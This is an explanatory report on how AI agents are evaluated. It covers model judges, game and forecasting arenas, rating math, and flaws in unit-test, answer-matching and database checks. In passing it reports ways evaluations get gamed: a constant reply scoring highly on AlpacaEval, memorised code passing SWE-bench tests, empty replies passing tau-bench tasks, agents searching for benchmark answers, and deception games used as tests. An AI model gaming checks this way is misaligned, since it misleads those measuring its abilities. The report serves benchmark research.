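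By late 2024, researchers had shown that a fixed reply unrelated to the instructions could get a top score, 86.5% after length correction according to Tsai and colleagues. The high correlation with human rankings was measured on ordinary submissions, so it is little evidence that a model's score is accurate when its developers have deliberately targeted the judge.

### Why it cannot grade an agent

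AlpacaEval judges a single reply to a single instruction, not the actions an agent took or their outcome. If two airline agents both told a traveller that she was on the 9.40 flight, but only one had changed her reservation, the judge might well prefer the more polite or detailed message, even if that agent hadn't changed the reservation.

AlpacaEval's official website describes the instructions as mainly simple and invites people to contribute harder sets, "such as for tool use". New instructions alone would not make it suitable for evaluating agents, because the judge would also need to see the agent's actions or inspect their results. It would also be strange to judge a booking task by comparing the agent's run with another agent's, since what matters is whether the booking exists, and the comparison would produce a winner even if both agents failed.

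Even for chatbots, the developers recommend AlpacaEval as a quick check during development and advise against using it to decide whether to release a model. The benchmark doesn't test for harmful behaviour, and its judges sometimes reward style over accuracy. The instructions do match one kind of real use, since win rates on them closely tracked win rates on requests people made to Alpaca's public demo (R² of 0.97, where 1 is a perfect fit). But those requests were made to a small model in 2023. The developers warn that because the instructions are simple, they probably understate the gap between the best models and weaker ones.

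### AlpacaEval in 2026

Researchers still use AlpacaEval 2, mainly to compare ways of training small open models on preference data. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) relies primarily on the length-controlled win rate. *LSC-DPO* (October 2026), which covers a similar method, uses AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench as its main tests. Its best version of Llama 3 8B scored 22.7% on AlpacaEval 2, so the old reference still left plenty of room for improvement. That reference would be far less useful for today's leading models, which would probably beat it almost every time. The official leaderboard was last updated on 27 December 2024, according to *What is AlpacaEval?* by the software company Klu.

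For chat replies, the closest replacement is Arena-Hard, which LMSYS launched in April 2024 with 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena. The judge writes its own answer, then chooses one of five verdicts, from a clear loss to a clear win. In the launch comparison, Arena-Hard agreed with Chatbot Arena on 89.1% of model pairs, compared with 81.2% for AlpacaEval 2, and cost $25 per model instead of $10. According to *JudgeArena* (2026), a tool for running such benchmarks, Arena-Hard 2.0 has 750 prompts, newer reference models and an adjustment for both length and formatting, which extends AlpacaEval's length correction.

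AlpacaEval 2 and the first version of Arena-Hard both used gpt-4-1106-preview as the judge, and that model is no longer available. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives its shutdown date as 26 March 2026 in one list and 23 October in another. The reference replies are still available, but a team testing a new model now has to use a different judge, so its scores will not be strictly comparable with the published ones.

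Some teams had already switched judges. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, used GPT-4.1 and cut the cost of judging by about 90%. Tsai and colleagues used GPT-4o. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) kept the 805 instructions but changed both the judge and the reference, comparing each trained model with its own untrained version. A 60% win rate in that setup means training improved the model by the judge's ratings, but it doesn't show how the model compares with GPT-4 Turbo.

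Changing the judge may change how models rank. Dubois and colleagues tried three judges on five models, and all three judges ranked the models in the same order, but those models were far apart in quality. *LSC-DPO* re-tested eight models that were much more alike, all published variants of Llama 3 8B, on Arena-Hard with GPT-4.1 in place of the retired judge. Each variant had received extra training on preference data, and all eight scored below the version without it. The same variants had not shown this pattern on AlpacaEval 2 or MT-Bench, and their order in the re-test also differed substantially from earlier Arena-Hard results.

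The replacement judges will not last long either. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January 2027.

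## Can agents be ranked by competition instead of annotated answers?

Chess games can be scored without an answer key because a short program can apply the rules to determine who won. Nobody has to write out the right moves beforehand or judge the play afterwards. Forecasts are similar. If an agent gives a company a 70% chance of going public by March, anyone can check in March whether it did.

Contests like these can rank agents without annotated answers, although people still choose the games and write the forecasting questions. The results are also relative, since a win is evidence that an agent did better than a particular opponent at a particular game. In some contests, the players or a panel of other models vote on who wins, so the ranking again depends on model judges.

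### Describing a word without giving it away

*Leveraging Word Guessing Games to Assess the Intelligence of Large Language Models* proposed two tests, DEEP and SpyGame. DEEP tests one model at a time by giving it a word, such as "Batman". The model first describes the word in up to 100 words, clearly enough for someone to guess it easily. Then it lists similar words and describes what they have in common in up to 10 words, so that nobody can tell which word it was given.

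GPT-4 scores each description from 1 to 5 on how well it matches the target word, and again on how well it matches a distractor, a similar word chosen in advance. A clear description should match only the target, while an evasive one should match the target less and the distractor more.

The test covered eight models and 40 words. Writing clear descriptions was too easy to separate the best models, since all four OpenAI models scored 5.00 on the target word. For evasive descriptions, GPT-4 had the best distractor score but came seventh out of eight on the target score, where lower was better. Baichuan-7B, a small open model with the worst clear descriptions, came first on the target score. Its evasive descriptions hardly matched the distractor either, so they were probably poor.

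As a check on GPT-4's marking, two people scored the descriptions from three of the models. These are the average marks for evasive descriptions:

| Model that wrote the description | Target, marked by GPT-4 (lower is better) | Target, marked by people | Distractor, marked by GPT-4 (higher is better) | Distractor, marked by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3.81 | 3.83 | 2.35 | 2.15 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 4.76 | 3.46 | 2.68 | 2.44 |
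| GPT-4 | 4.38 | 2.85 | 3.06 | 2.83 |

GPT-4's marks and the human marks produce the same distractor ranking but different target rankings. In the target ranking, Vicuna comes first by GPT-4's marks and last by the human ones. The two human markers used the scale very differently (one gave GPT-4's descriptions 2.08 and the other 3.62), yet both put the three models in the same order. The researchers took the human scores as confirmation of their method. Those scores support the conclusion that GPT-4 was the most evasive of the three, but they contradict half of the automatic marks behind that conclusion.

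The problem may be the marking prompt, whose criterion is how accurately a description matches the word. "A hero who protects a city" is accurate for Batman, even though a reader couldn't tell whether it meant Batman or Superman. Asking someone to guess the word would have measured evasiveness more directly.

### Finding the spy

SpyGame comes closer to that because other players try to expose the agent. Three villagers receive one word, such as "BERT", and the spy receives a similar one, such as "GPT". No player, including the spy, is told who the spy is. In each round, the players describe their words in turn, try to infer each other's words and roles, and vote. The player with the most votes leaves the game. The villagers win if they vote out the spy, and the spy wins if it survives until only two players remain.

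The model under test always played the spy, against three copies of GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-4 won 33% of its games, GPT-3.5-Turbo 21%, text-davinci-003 18% and text-davinci-002 16%. All four rates are below chance. If the players voted at random, the spy would survive the first vote three times in four and the second two times in three, and so win half its games.

The paper is unclear about how many games each model played. It defines the win rate as an average over 100 games, but also describes 100 experiments for each of 100 words, which would make 10,000. The difference matters because the standard error of a win rate p over n independent games is √(p(1 − p)/n). For GPT-4 over 100 games, that gives:

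√(0.33 × 0.67 / 100) = 0.047

With 100 games, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4 is about two standard errors either side of its win rate, or 24% to 42%, and the interval for GPT-3.5-Turbo is 13% to 29%. The 12-point gap between their win rates has an interval of roughly 0 to 24 points, so there would be some doubt that GPT-4 was better. The other three models would be indistinguishable. With 10,000 games, the interval around each win rate would be less than one point either side, and every gap would be statistically significant.

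Two repeat experiments with GPT-4 gave win rates of 34% and 32%. If each experiment had 100 games, GPT-4 won 99 of 300 across all three experiments, which puts its lead over GPT-3.5-Turbo at between 2 and 22 percentage points. This is reasonable evidence that GPT-4 was better at this game, but the range is too wide to show how much better.

### Votes for no reason

In SpyGame the rules count the votes, but language models cast them. The researchers therefore tested whether players voted for reasons unrelated to the descriptions. They had every player say only a row of dots, so nothing identified the spy, and recorded who received the votes:

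| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of speaking | 32.5% | 27.6% | 20.3% | 19.6% |
| Order in the list of voting options | 43.4% | 6.6% | 50.0% | – |

Unbiased voting would have given each speaker about 25% and each option about 33%, since players could not vote for themselves and so had only three options. Names also mattered. In a game with Jack, Mary, Alice and Tom, the players were more suspicious of Jack and Tom.

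To counter this, the main experiments shuffled the speaking order and the list of options, and called the players "Player 1" to "Player 4", the names that drew the most even votes. As with AlpacaEval's judge, shuffling removes the unfairness but leaves some noise, which probably makes good and bad spies look more alike than they are.

### What the spy game measures

SpyGame is meant to test strategic deception and theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and think. The spy's guesses make it doubtful that the game does so. Before the first vote, GPT-4 correctly identified itself as the spy in only 17% of games, worse than picking one of the four players at random, so it can't usually have been hiding on purpose at that stage. It guessed the other players' word correctly 38% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, and this may have helped it give descriptions that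 fitted in.

The result also depends partly on the scaffold, which prompted the agent to guess words and reason about roles before it spoke. GPT-4's win rate fell to 26% without the guessing step and to 21% without the reasoning step. GPT-3.5-Turbo also won 21% of its games with the full scaffold. However, 100 games would be too few to measure these drops precisely.

Every game was also against GPT-3.5-Turbo, so the win rate only measures how well a model blends in among players with GPT-3.5-Turbo's habits. More attentive villagers might catch all four spies almost every time, or catch some much more often than others.

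*MINDGAMES* (2026), a report by the organisers and participants of an agent competition, shows how badly opponents' errors can distort a ranking. The competition had 944 agents from 76 teams. One of its four games was Secret Mafia, in which two of the six players secretly belong to the mafia and the others try to vote them out. In the final stage, half of the games contained at least one error, usually an invalid move. The top-ranked agent in the division for small models made errors in only 4 of its 130 games, but its opponents made them in 129. In 61 of those games, an opponent's error caused a forfeit.

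Games that ended early lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with 8 to 12 in a normal game, so players had little time to deceive each other. Following the rules is a useful skill in an agent, but it isn't what Secret Mafia is supposed to test. The organisers suggest a rule of thumb: if more than about 30% of games contain errors and the typical aborted game ends less than halfway through, the ranking mostly reflects who survived other players' mistakes.

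How the software handles errors also matters. In the competition's three-player version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, players repeatedly choose to cooperate with or betray each other. The game recorded no errors, partly because the software replaced every invalid move with "cooperate".

Roles can also distort the results, because mafia players generally won more often than villagers. An agent that happened to draw the mafia role more often would look better than it was, so the organisers recommend reporting win rates for each role. They have also published a fixed set of strong agents with low error rates, so future agents can all play the same opponents.

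### Auto-Arena

A contest can also be a debate. *Auto-Arena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to write the questions, compete and choose the winner. First, an examiner model writes questions in eight categories, including maths, coding and role-play. Two models then debate each question over three rounds. They answer, criticise each other's answers and ask follow-up questions designed to expose weaknesses. Finally, five judges read the debate and vote, then read each other's reasons and vote again. The judges are the five highest-ranked models at that point, excluding the two debaters and any model from the same family.

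Each pair of models debated 40 times. To save money, the researchers ran a Swiss-style tournament, in which each model meets only a few others of similar rank. With nine models and four opponents each, this takes 18 pairings instead of 36.

Zhao and colleagues compared the final ranking with human votes on Chatbot Arena. The Spearman correlation was 92.14% (0.92 on the scale used for AlpacaEval) for 15 models and 91.67% for the first nine. The correlation for those nine fell to 86.67% when the judges saw only the initial answers and no debate, and to 88.33% when the judges didn't discuss their verdicts.

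These differences are smaller than they look. In a ranking of nine, swapping two neighbours in an otherwise perfect order lowers the correlation by 1.67 points, so the gain from the debates equals three such swaps. The paper also reports lower correlations for other benchmarks, including 85.71% for Arena-Hard. A ranking of nine models without ties cannot produce that number, so the comparison probably used fewer models.

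The discussion raised agreement between pairs of judges from 53% to 64%, close to the 67% that the paper gives for human annotators on MT-Bench. However, the judges had read each other's arguments before voting again, so their verdicts were no longer independent. Some may have corrected a mistake, while others may have followed the majority.

Auto-Arena removes almost all the human work from the three jobs in an evaluation. The examiner still receives a sample question, and the first committee and pairings depend on scores from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with an answer key. Unlike a chess program, the committee can be wrong about who won. Because a debate also tests how well a model argues, a persuasive model could win with a worse answer. Like AlpacaEval, the method judges only what a model writes, so it doesn't evaluate an agent's actions.

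### Turning wins into ratings

Win rates are hard to compare when agents have played different opponents. Winning 60% of games against strong players may be more impressive than winning 80% against weak ones. Most arenas deal with this by using the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each player a strength γ (gamma) and assumes that:

P(A beats B) = γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B)

Suppose agent A beats agent B in 15 of 20 games, and B beats agent C in 12 of 20. A and C never meet. If C's strength is set at 1, B's is 1.5, because B won 12 games to C's 8. A won 15 games to B's 5, so its strength is 3 × 1.5 = 4.5. The model predicts that A would beat C in 4.5 / 5.5, or about 82%, of games.

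Leaderboards usually convert strengths to the Elo scale, which comes from chess, using the formula R = 400 × log₁₀ γ. This puts C at 0, B at 70 and A at 261. Only the differences between ratings matter, since adding 1,000 to every rating wouldn't change any prediction. A lead of 400 points means 10-to-1 odds of winning.

The original Elo system updates ratings after every game. A's lead of 191 points over B gives it a 75% chance of winning. With a common step size of 32, A would gain 32 × (1 − 0.75) = 8 points for a win and lose 32 × 0.75 = 24 for a defeat. Gradual updates suit human players, whose skill changes over time. A fixed version of a model doesn't improve with practice, so it makes more sense to fit all the results at once, as Auto-Arena does.

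Real results rarely fit together as neatly as those in the example, so the software looks for the strengths that best explain them. The model can't represent a rock-paper-scissors pattern in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. It would give all three similar ratings, hiding the fact that each usually loses to one of the others.

### Game arenas in 2025 and 2026

Google DeepMind and the data-science competition site Kaggle launched Game Arena in 2025, starting with chess. According to the chess news site Chessdom, each pair of models played more than 40 matches without tools, and OpenAI's o3 won an accompanying exhibition tournament.

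An agent can come first in such a tournament without playing well, because the ranking only compares it with the other entrants. In *ChessArena* (2026), a separate test of 13 language models, none could beat Maia-1100, a chess program that plays like a human amateur, and some lost to an opponent that moved at random.

Chess also has no hidden information. In February 2026, Game Arena added poker, to test how models handle risk, and Werewolf, a game much like Secret Mafia. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) describes Werewolf as a way to test whether a model can detect manipulation and how well it can deceive others.

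By November, the arena had ten games and 39 models. Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, combined 147,015 matches into a single Bradley-Terry ranking in which each game had equal weight. These were the top five models and the lowest-ranked one:

| Model | Rating | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 424 | 416–432 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 361 | 354–368 |
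| Claude Fable 5.2 | 356 | 349–364 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 313 | 306–321 |
| GPT-5.5 | 284 | 277–290 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78 | 69–86 |

Gemini 4 Carbon is rated 63 points above second-placed Gemini 4 Argon, so it should score about 59% against Argon, counting a draw as half a win. It should score about 88% against GPT-6 Luna.

The intervals cover only the uncertainty from playing a limited number of matches, not the choice of games, which can affect the ratings a great deal. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost identical ratings in an earlier release, but Opus 5 won head-to-head in every board game except chess, while Sol won at poker and bargaining. Adding more board games would presumably have put Opus 5 ahead. Plomecka and colleagues also warn that the ratings depend on which models take part.

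The rules of a game can also favour one side. In Dark Hex, a board game in which players can't see each other's pieces, the player who moved first won 61.6% of 2,424 games. In Four in a Row, the first player can always win with perfect play. Game Arena can correct for this by having two models play from the same starting position twice, swapping sides for the second game.

Nobody had to judge these matches, but the models' usage cost $1.44 million. Poker accounted for 72.5% of that because each match consisted of 100 hands. Playing every pairing the maximum number of times would have cost $3.81 million. To avoid this, the scheduling software estimates the confidence that one model is better than another at a game, and starts to cut the number of planned matches once that confidence passes 95%. For example, a target of 100 matches falls to 78 at 98% confidence and 48 at 99%.

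To check that the method doesn't distort the ranking, the researchers applied it to a completed chess tournament of 6,120 matches. With only 1,462 of those matches, it produced nearly the same ranking as the full tournament, with a correlation of 0.997. They haven't been able to repeat this check for games other than chess, because playing all the missing matches would cost another $2.4 million.

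### Fixed opponents

Fixed opponents make scores easier to compare across tests. *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) gave each model an hour to write a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft. The programs then played against each other, against three simple demonstration programs, and against nine competitive programs written by people. The human-written programs don't change between tests, so a later model's results against them can be compared with an earlier model's if the maps and other conditions stay the same.

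Games against human-written programs can also show how far language models trail those programs, which an arena with only language models cannot. In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (October 2026), GPT-6 Astra had the highest score but won only 7% of its games against three of the best human-written programs.

The model rankings still depended on the setup. In September, every model used the same scaffold, and Claude Opus 5.5 was level with GPT-6 Astra at the top. In October, each model used its developer's scaffold, usually with a higher reasoning setting, and Opus 5.5 fell clearly behind. The scoring method also changed, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the scaffold.

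Fixed opponents also have drawbacks. Developers can train an agent to exploit an opponent's weaknesses, and an opponent stops being useful once every new model beats it. In the MINDGAMES competition, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the games ranked ahead of agents based on GPT-5. Training for a game can therefore matter more than a model's general strength, which makes game scores a problematic measure of general ability.

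### Forecasting contests

Forecasting tests a skill that people use outside games, and nobody can leak the answers because they don't exist yet. The forecasting site Metaculus runs regular contests in which AI agents, or "bots", estimate the probability of future events. Typical questions are how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in a quarter, or whether OpenAI will file to go public by a certain date. Ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions, and Metaculus hides their forecasts so the bots can't copy them.

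A forecast earns a better score when it gives a higher probability to what actually happens. When Metaculus compares two forecasts on a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between those probabilities. Suppose a bot gives an event an 80% chance and the professionals give it 70%. If the event happens, the bot scores 100 × ln(0.8 / 0.7), or about +13. If it doesn't, the bot is penalized for its overconfidence and scores 100 × ln(0.2 / 0.3), or about −41.

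Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average score per question of a team of leading bots against the professionals in each season. Negative numbers mean that the professionals did better:

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
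| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in summer 2026 was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). That doesn't prove the teams were equally good, because the contest can't detect small differences. In the spring, when the teams had 99 questions in common, the 95% confidence interval was 3.6 points either side of the result. If scores vary as much in future, confirming a lead of 0.26 points would take about 19,000 questions. The improvement since 2025 is much larger than this uncertainty.

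The comparison also depends on how Metaculus forms the teams. It combines the forecasts of the ten best bots, mostly by taking the median. A team of all 274 bots in the summer contest scored much worse, at −12.08. Individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

An average score doesn't show how often a team won or by how much. In spring 2026, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins, so the overall result was close. An Elo or Bradley-Terry rating, which counts wins but not their margins, would have put the professionals much further ahead.

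As in the game arenas, the contest ranks whole agents. Metaculus enters its own bots, which give different models the same simple prompt and a summary of the news. In the spring, for the first time, none of these bots reached the top ten, and only one made the top 20. The winning bot combined several search tools and ran its forecasts more than once. A Metaculus survey of developers after an earlier contest found that scaffolds made a much larger difference once everyone was using leading models.

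Other contests show similar results for AI forecasters as a whole. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. In August, a bot was leading the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and bots, and bots held five of the top ten places (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*).

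Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes that AI has caught up, arguing that an AI that relies on prediction-market prices will overreact to news whenever the market does. The company also says that language models have not matched its superforecasters in client work, though it admits that the sample is small. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the outcome, but copying is still a concern because a bot that repeats a market price can score well without much forecasting skill.

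Forecasting scores are also relative, because they depend on how hard the questions are. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that correctly predicting every sunrise would not impress anyone. A score is informative only when other forecasters, preferably some of known ability, answer the same questions.

Contests scored by events are slow and need some human work. People have to write questions with a clear outcome, decide what happened, and throw out questions that turn out to be faulty. Results take weeks or months to arrive, and developers may have replaced the model by then. The method therefore favours short-term questions, and good performance on them is weaker evidence of how well a model can forecast the next decade.

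Some forecasting questions never get an answer. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists among the remaining challenges conditional forecasts, such as how a Democratic election victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. If the Democrats lose, nobody finds out what would have happened had they won. Even if they win, we observe only one outcome and can't see what the market would have done if they had lost.

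## How do programs check an agent's work, and when are they wrong?

Most agent benchmarks use a programmatic check, so unlike forecasting contests, they don't have to wait for events to settle each question. The check costs very little to run, and nobody has to read the results. But people still have to write its rule or the correct result it compares against, and any mistake they make can affect every agent that takes the test.

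Four well-known benchmarks use different kinds of check:

| Check | Benchmark | What the program compares | What people wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | SWE-bench | The behaviour of the repaired software with the expected behaviour | The problem report, the original fix and the tests |
| Answer matching | GAIA | The agent's final answer with a reference answer | The question and its answer |
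| State comparison | τ-bench | The final database with the correct database | The company's rules, the customer's instructions and the correct changes |
| Web-page rules | WebArena | Text in the reply or on a page with the expected text | The task, the expected text and where to look for it |

### Outcome validity and task validity

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set out two conditions that a benchmark has to meet. Outcome validity means that the benchmark marks a task as passed exactly when the agent has done it. Task validity means that an agent can do the task exactly when it has the ability being tested. Together they form a chain:

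agent has the ability ⇔ agent does the task ⇔ check gives a pass

In the airline example, the script that omits the 11.15 flight lacks outcome validity because it fails an agent that made a good booking. The test lacks task validity if the flight search goes down while it is running, since even a capable agent could not rebook the traveller. It also lacks task validity if the test system lists only one flight on Wednesday, because an agent could then choose correctly without comparing times or prices.

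### Unit tests

A unit test is a short program that runs a piece of software and checks the result. *SWE-bench* (2023) uses such tests to grade repairs to 12 open-source projects written in Python. Its 2,294 problems come from issues (fault reports or feature requests) that programmers had already resolved. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix, but not the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the agent has fixed the issue, while others check that the rest of the software still works. The agent has to pass them all.

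Programmers wrote the issues, fixes and tests in SWE-bench as part of their normal work, which gave its developers a great deal of human annotation that they didn't have to commission. But the programmers wrote each problem's tests to confirm one particular fix, so the tests may reject other valid ones. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers check 1,699 of the problems for unfairness, with three engineers reviewing each problem independently. The 500 problems that OpenAI kept became SWE-bench Verified.

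The review missed many faults. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details of the original fix that a valid solution didn't need. One test looked for a function called "get_annotation", which the issue never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the problem didn't describe. One problem described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three bugs.

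That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark, and there may be more among the other 362. If no agent could solve the 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best published score was 80.9%, so agents could have improved by only about 3 percentage points.

However, some models passed tests that should have been nearly impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 such problems. In one, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the issue did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the software release that introduced the setting. Tests that require details the issue doesn't clearly specify can therefore reward a model that has memorized parts of the project from its training data.

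Tests can also be too weak. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which incorrect fixes passed on about 5% of SWE-bench Verified problems. One involved seaborn, a library for drawing charts, which mishandled missing values when fitting a curve. The test removed x and y values from the same rows. An incorrect fix passed by dropping the gaps from each column separately. If an x value were missing from one row and a y value from another, that fix would pair up the wrong numbers. Weak tests raised scores by only about 2%, but they changed many leaderboard positions because the top agents were so close together. (The paper puts the share at 24% in one place and 40.9% in another.)

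### Would maintainers accept the fixes?

Software that passes its tests can still be unusable. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compared the benchmark's test results with the judgments of maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts. METR, which measures AI agents' abilities, recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. They reviewed 296 fixes by five models without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. Of these, 265 had passed the tests.

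The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and accepted only 68% of them, although the projects had accepted them all years before. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% acceptance would score 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance was still 24.2 percentage points below the test scores on average, compared with 34.9 points before it.

The maintainers' reasons ranged from poor style to fixes that broke other code or didn't solve the problem. Unit tests check only whether code works, so a maintainer who rejects untidy code isn't showing that the test was wrong. The gap between test results and maintainers' decisions is an error only if readers take a SWE-bench score to mean the share of real issues an agent could resolve without further help, as many do.

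The comparison also somewhat disadvantaged the agents because they had only one attempt, while a human programmer can usually revise a fix after a maintainer's comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may write code that maintainers like better.

METR found little sign of tests rejecting good work. Maintainers reviewed fixes that had failed the tests for 27 issues and found a valid fix for only one (3.7%). That is lower than the 16% in OpenAI's audit, but the sample is too small to show whether the two results conflict. The 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 19%, which includes OpenAI's figure.

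### Matching a short answer

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) made checking easier by using only questions with one short answer. One question asks how many people enrolled in a clinical trial on acne patients, according to the US National Institutes of Health website. The agent may need several steps to find the page, but the program only has to compare the agent's final answer with "90". Minor differences in format don't matter, so in another example "$89706.00" matched a reference answer without the dollar sign.

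Most of the work went into making sure each question had only one correct answer. The question writers recorded their answers and the steps and tools they used. Two other people then answered each question independently. Only 68% of the questions were good as written, and the team corrected or removed the rest. Mialon and colleagues estimate that each question took two hours of human work, or about 930 hours for all 466. They doubt that a program could write questions of the same variety and quality.

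Answers can still go out of date. A Wikipedia editor might remove the fact that a question depends on, so many questions specify the date or version of a page.

The program also doesn't check how the agent found its answer. GPT-4 without a web browser correctly answered some questions that annotators had needed to browse for, mostly because it remembered facts from its training data. Checking only the answer is reasonable if the aim is to measure whether an assistant can answer questions, but it weakens GAIA as a test of browsing. The agents that searched Hugging Face for benchmark answers would also get full marks if they found them.

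Requiring a short reference answer limits which questions the benchmark can include. Mialon and colleagues acknowledge that real users ask vaguer questions, which a good assistant might handle by citing its sources or choosing the most trustworthy answer. They left such questions out because a program can't easily grade the replies.

### Comparing databases

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents that change records for customers of a shop or an airline. The simulated airline has 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. GPT-4 plays the customer, following written instructions that the agent cannot see. In one retail task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to know both amounts. The instructions also describe her as in debt, sad and "very brief".

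When the conversation ends, a program calculates the score:

score = (database is correct) × (replies contain the required information)

Each part is scored 1 or 0, and the agent has to get both right. In the water-bottle task, the return must be the only change to the database, and the agent's messages must include "54.04" and "41.64". The agent can look up records in any order and phrase its messages however it likes.

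This check works only if every task has exactly one correct final database. The developers designed the databases, tools and company rules by hand, then used GPT-4 to help fill the databases with invented data. They wrote each customer's instructions, watched an agent attempt the task and removed any ambiguity they noticed. To find remaining faults, they ran every retail task more than 40 times and inspected the ones with low success rates.

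The program can still fail a good solution, as it did with Claude Opus 4.5's airline loophole in the later τ²-bench. It can also pass a bad one. For example, an agent might process a return without asking the customer to confirm, which breaks the shop's rules but leaves the same records as if it had asked. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a run can pass without being fully successful.

The simulated customer also makes errors. In one run, it didn't check that the lamp the agent recommended was what it wanted before approving it. Yao and colleagues examined 40 failed retail runs by GPT-4o. Four failed because of typos or ambiguity in the customer's instructions, which the team then corrected. The agent was at fault in the other 36.

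### The agent that did nothing

A more serious flaw affected tasks in which the agent should refuse a request. Suppose a customer asks the airline to cancel a non-refundable ticket and return the money:

1. A competent agent looks up the booking, reads the rules and refuses.
2. The correct final database is therefore the same as the original one.
3. An agent that gives an empty reply also leaves the database unchanged, so it gets 1 for the first part of the score.
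4. The developers listed no information that the reply must contain, so the agent gets 1 for the second part too.
5. The score is 1 × 1 = 1, and the empty reply passes.

Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that did nothing passed 19 of the 50 airline tasks (38%) and 6% of the retail tasks. GPT-4o, the best model in the original tests, had passed 35.2% of the airline tasks. The do-nothing agent passed tasks without helping anyone because it never made a change that the rules forbade.

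These free passes make other scores hard to interpret. An agent that passes 30 of the 50 airline tasks scores 60%. If its passes include all 19 tasks that need no action, it has completed only 11 of the other 31, or 35%.

The flaw also makes the benchmark's consistency measure misleading. This measure, pass^k, is the chance that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at the same task. GPT-4o's score on retail tasks fell from about 61% for one attempt to less than 25% for eight. The empty agent's score on airline tasks stayed at 38% for any number of attempts, so it looked perfectly consistent.

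Zhu and colleagues use this case to illustrate a lack of task validity, but their detailed assessment records it under outcome validity. Both descriptions make sense, depending on what the task is. If the agent only has to leave the ticket alone, the check correctly passes the empty agent, and the fault is that the task requires no skill. If the agent has to give the customer a justified refusal, the check wrongly passes an agent that hasn't given one.

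One fix would be to require the agent to give the correct reason for refusing. An easier precaution is to publish the score of an agent that does nothing, so readers can see how many tasks can be passed without doing anything. Of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, only GAIA included a comparable baseline, the score from typing each question into a search engine.

### Rules for web pages

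*WebArena* (2023) tests agents on self-contained copies of websites. In one task, the agent has to find art museums in Pittsburgh, plan a route between them on a map and add the route to a file in a software project. Tasks like this leave results in different places, so WebArena checks them with several kinds of rules. Some check the agent's reply for an exact answer or a phrase, and others check a particular part of a page or database. A language model grades some answers that could be worded in many ways, so the evaluation isn't entirely programmatic.

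People had to write each task, the expected result and the rule for finding it. Two annotators supplied the reference answers, but according to Zhu and colleagues, the developers had no process to guarantee that those answers were correct.

Both the rules and the judge passed replies they should have rejected. A rule that looks for a phrase will pass a reply that also contains irrelevant or wrong information. The judge accepted an empty reply for tasks with no possible answer. It also approved a wrong travel time when an agent gave 45 minutes for a walk and 8 for a drive, which add up to 53 minutes; the correct total was 63. Zhu and colleagues estimate that such problems raised agents' scores by 1.4% to 5.2%.

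Rules for pages check only the part that should have changed, so an agent could complete the task, damage something else, and still pass. But exact matching can fail a correct answer because it is worded unexpectedly. A full test of the rules therefore has to measure both precision (the share of passes that are correct) and recall (the share of successful runs that pass).

Some WebArena tasks may be impossible. The copied forum limited how often users could act, which stopped some agents from finishing their work. People completed only 78% of the tasks, and *WebATLAS* (2025), a paper about a web agent, treats this as a sign that many tasks cannot be done. Human mistakes probably explain some of the failures, as they did in GAIA, where people answered 92% of the questions correctly. Researchers have since made WebArena-Lite, which has 165 tasks chosen for quality from the original 811.

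### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

To find out how common such problems were, Zhu and colleagues reviewed 17 agent benchmarks that leading AI developers used or that had won academic awards. They combined known faults with advice from fields such as software testing to produce the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It has separate lists for task validity, outcome validity and how openly a benchmark's developers report its weaknesses. One item is that the agent cannot access the correct answers during the test. A benchmark gets one point for each item it satisfies.

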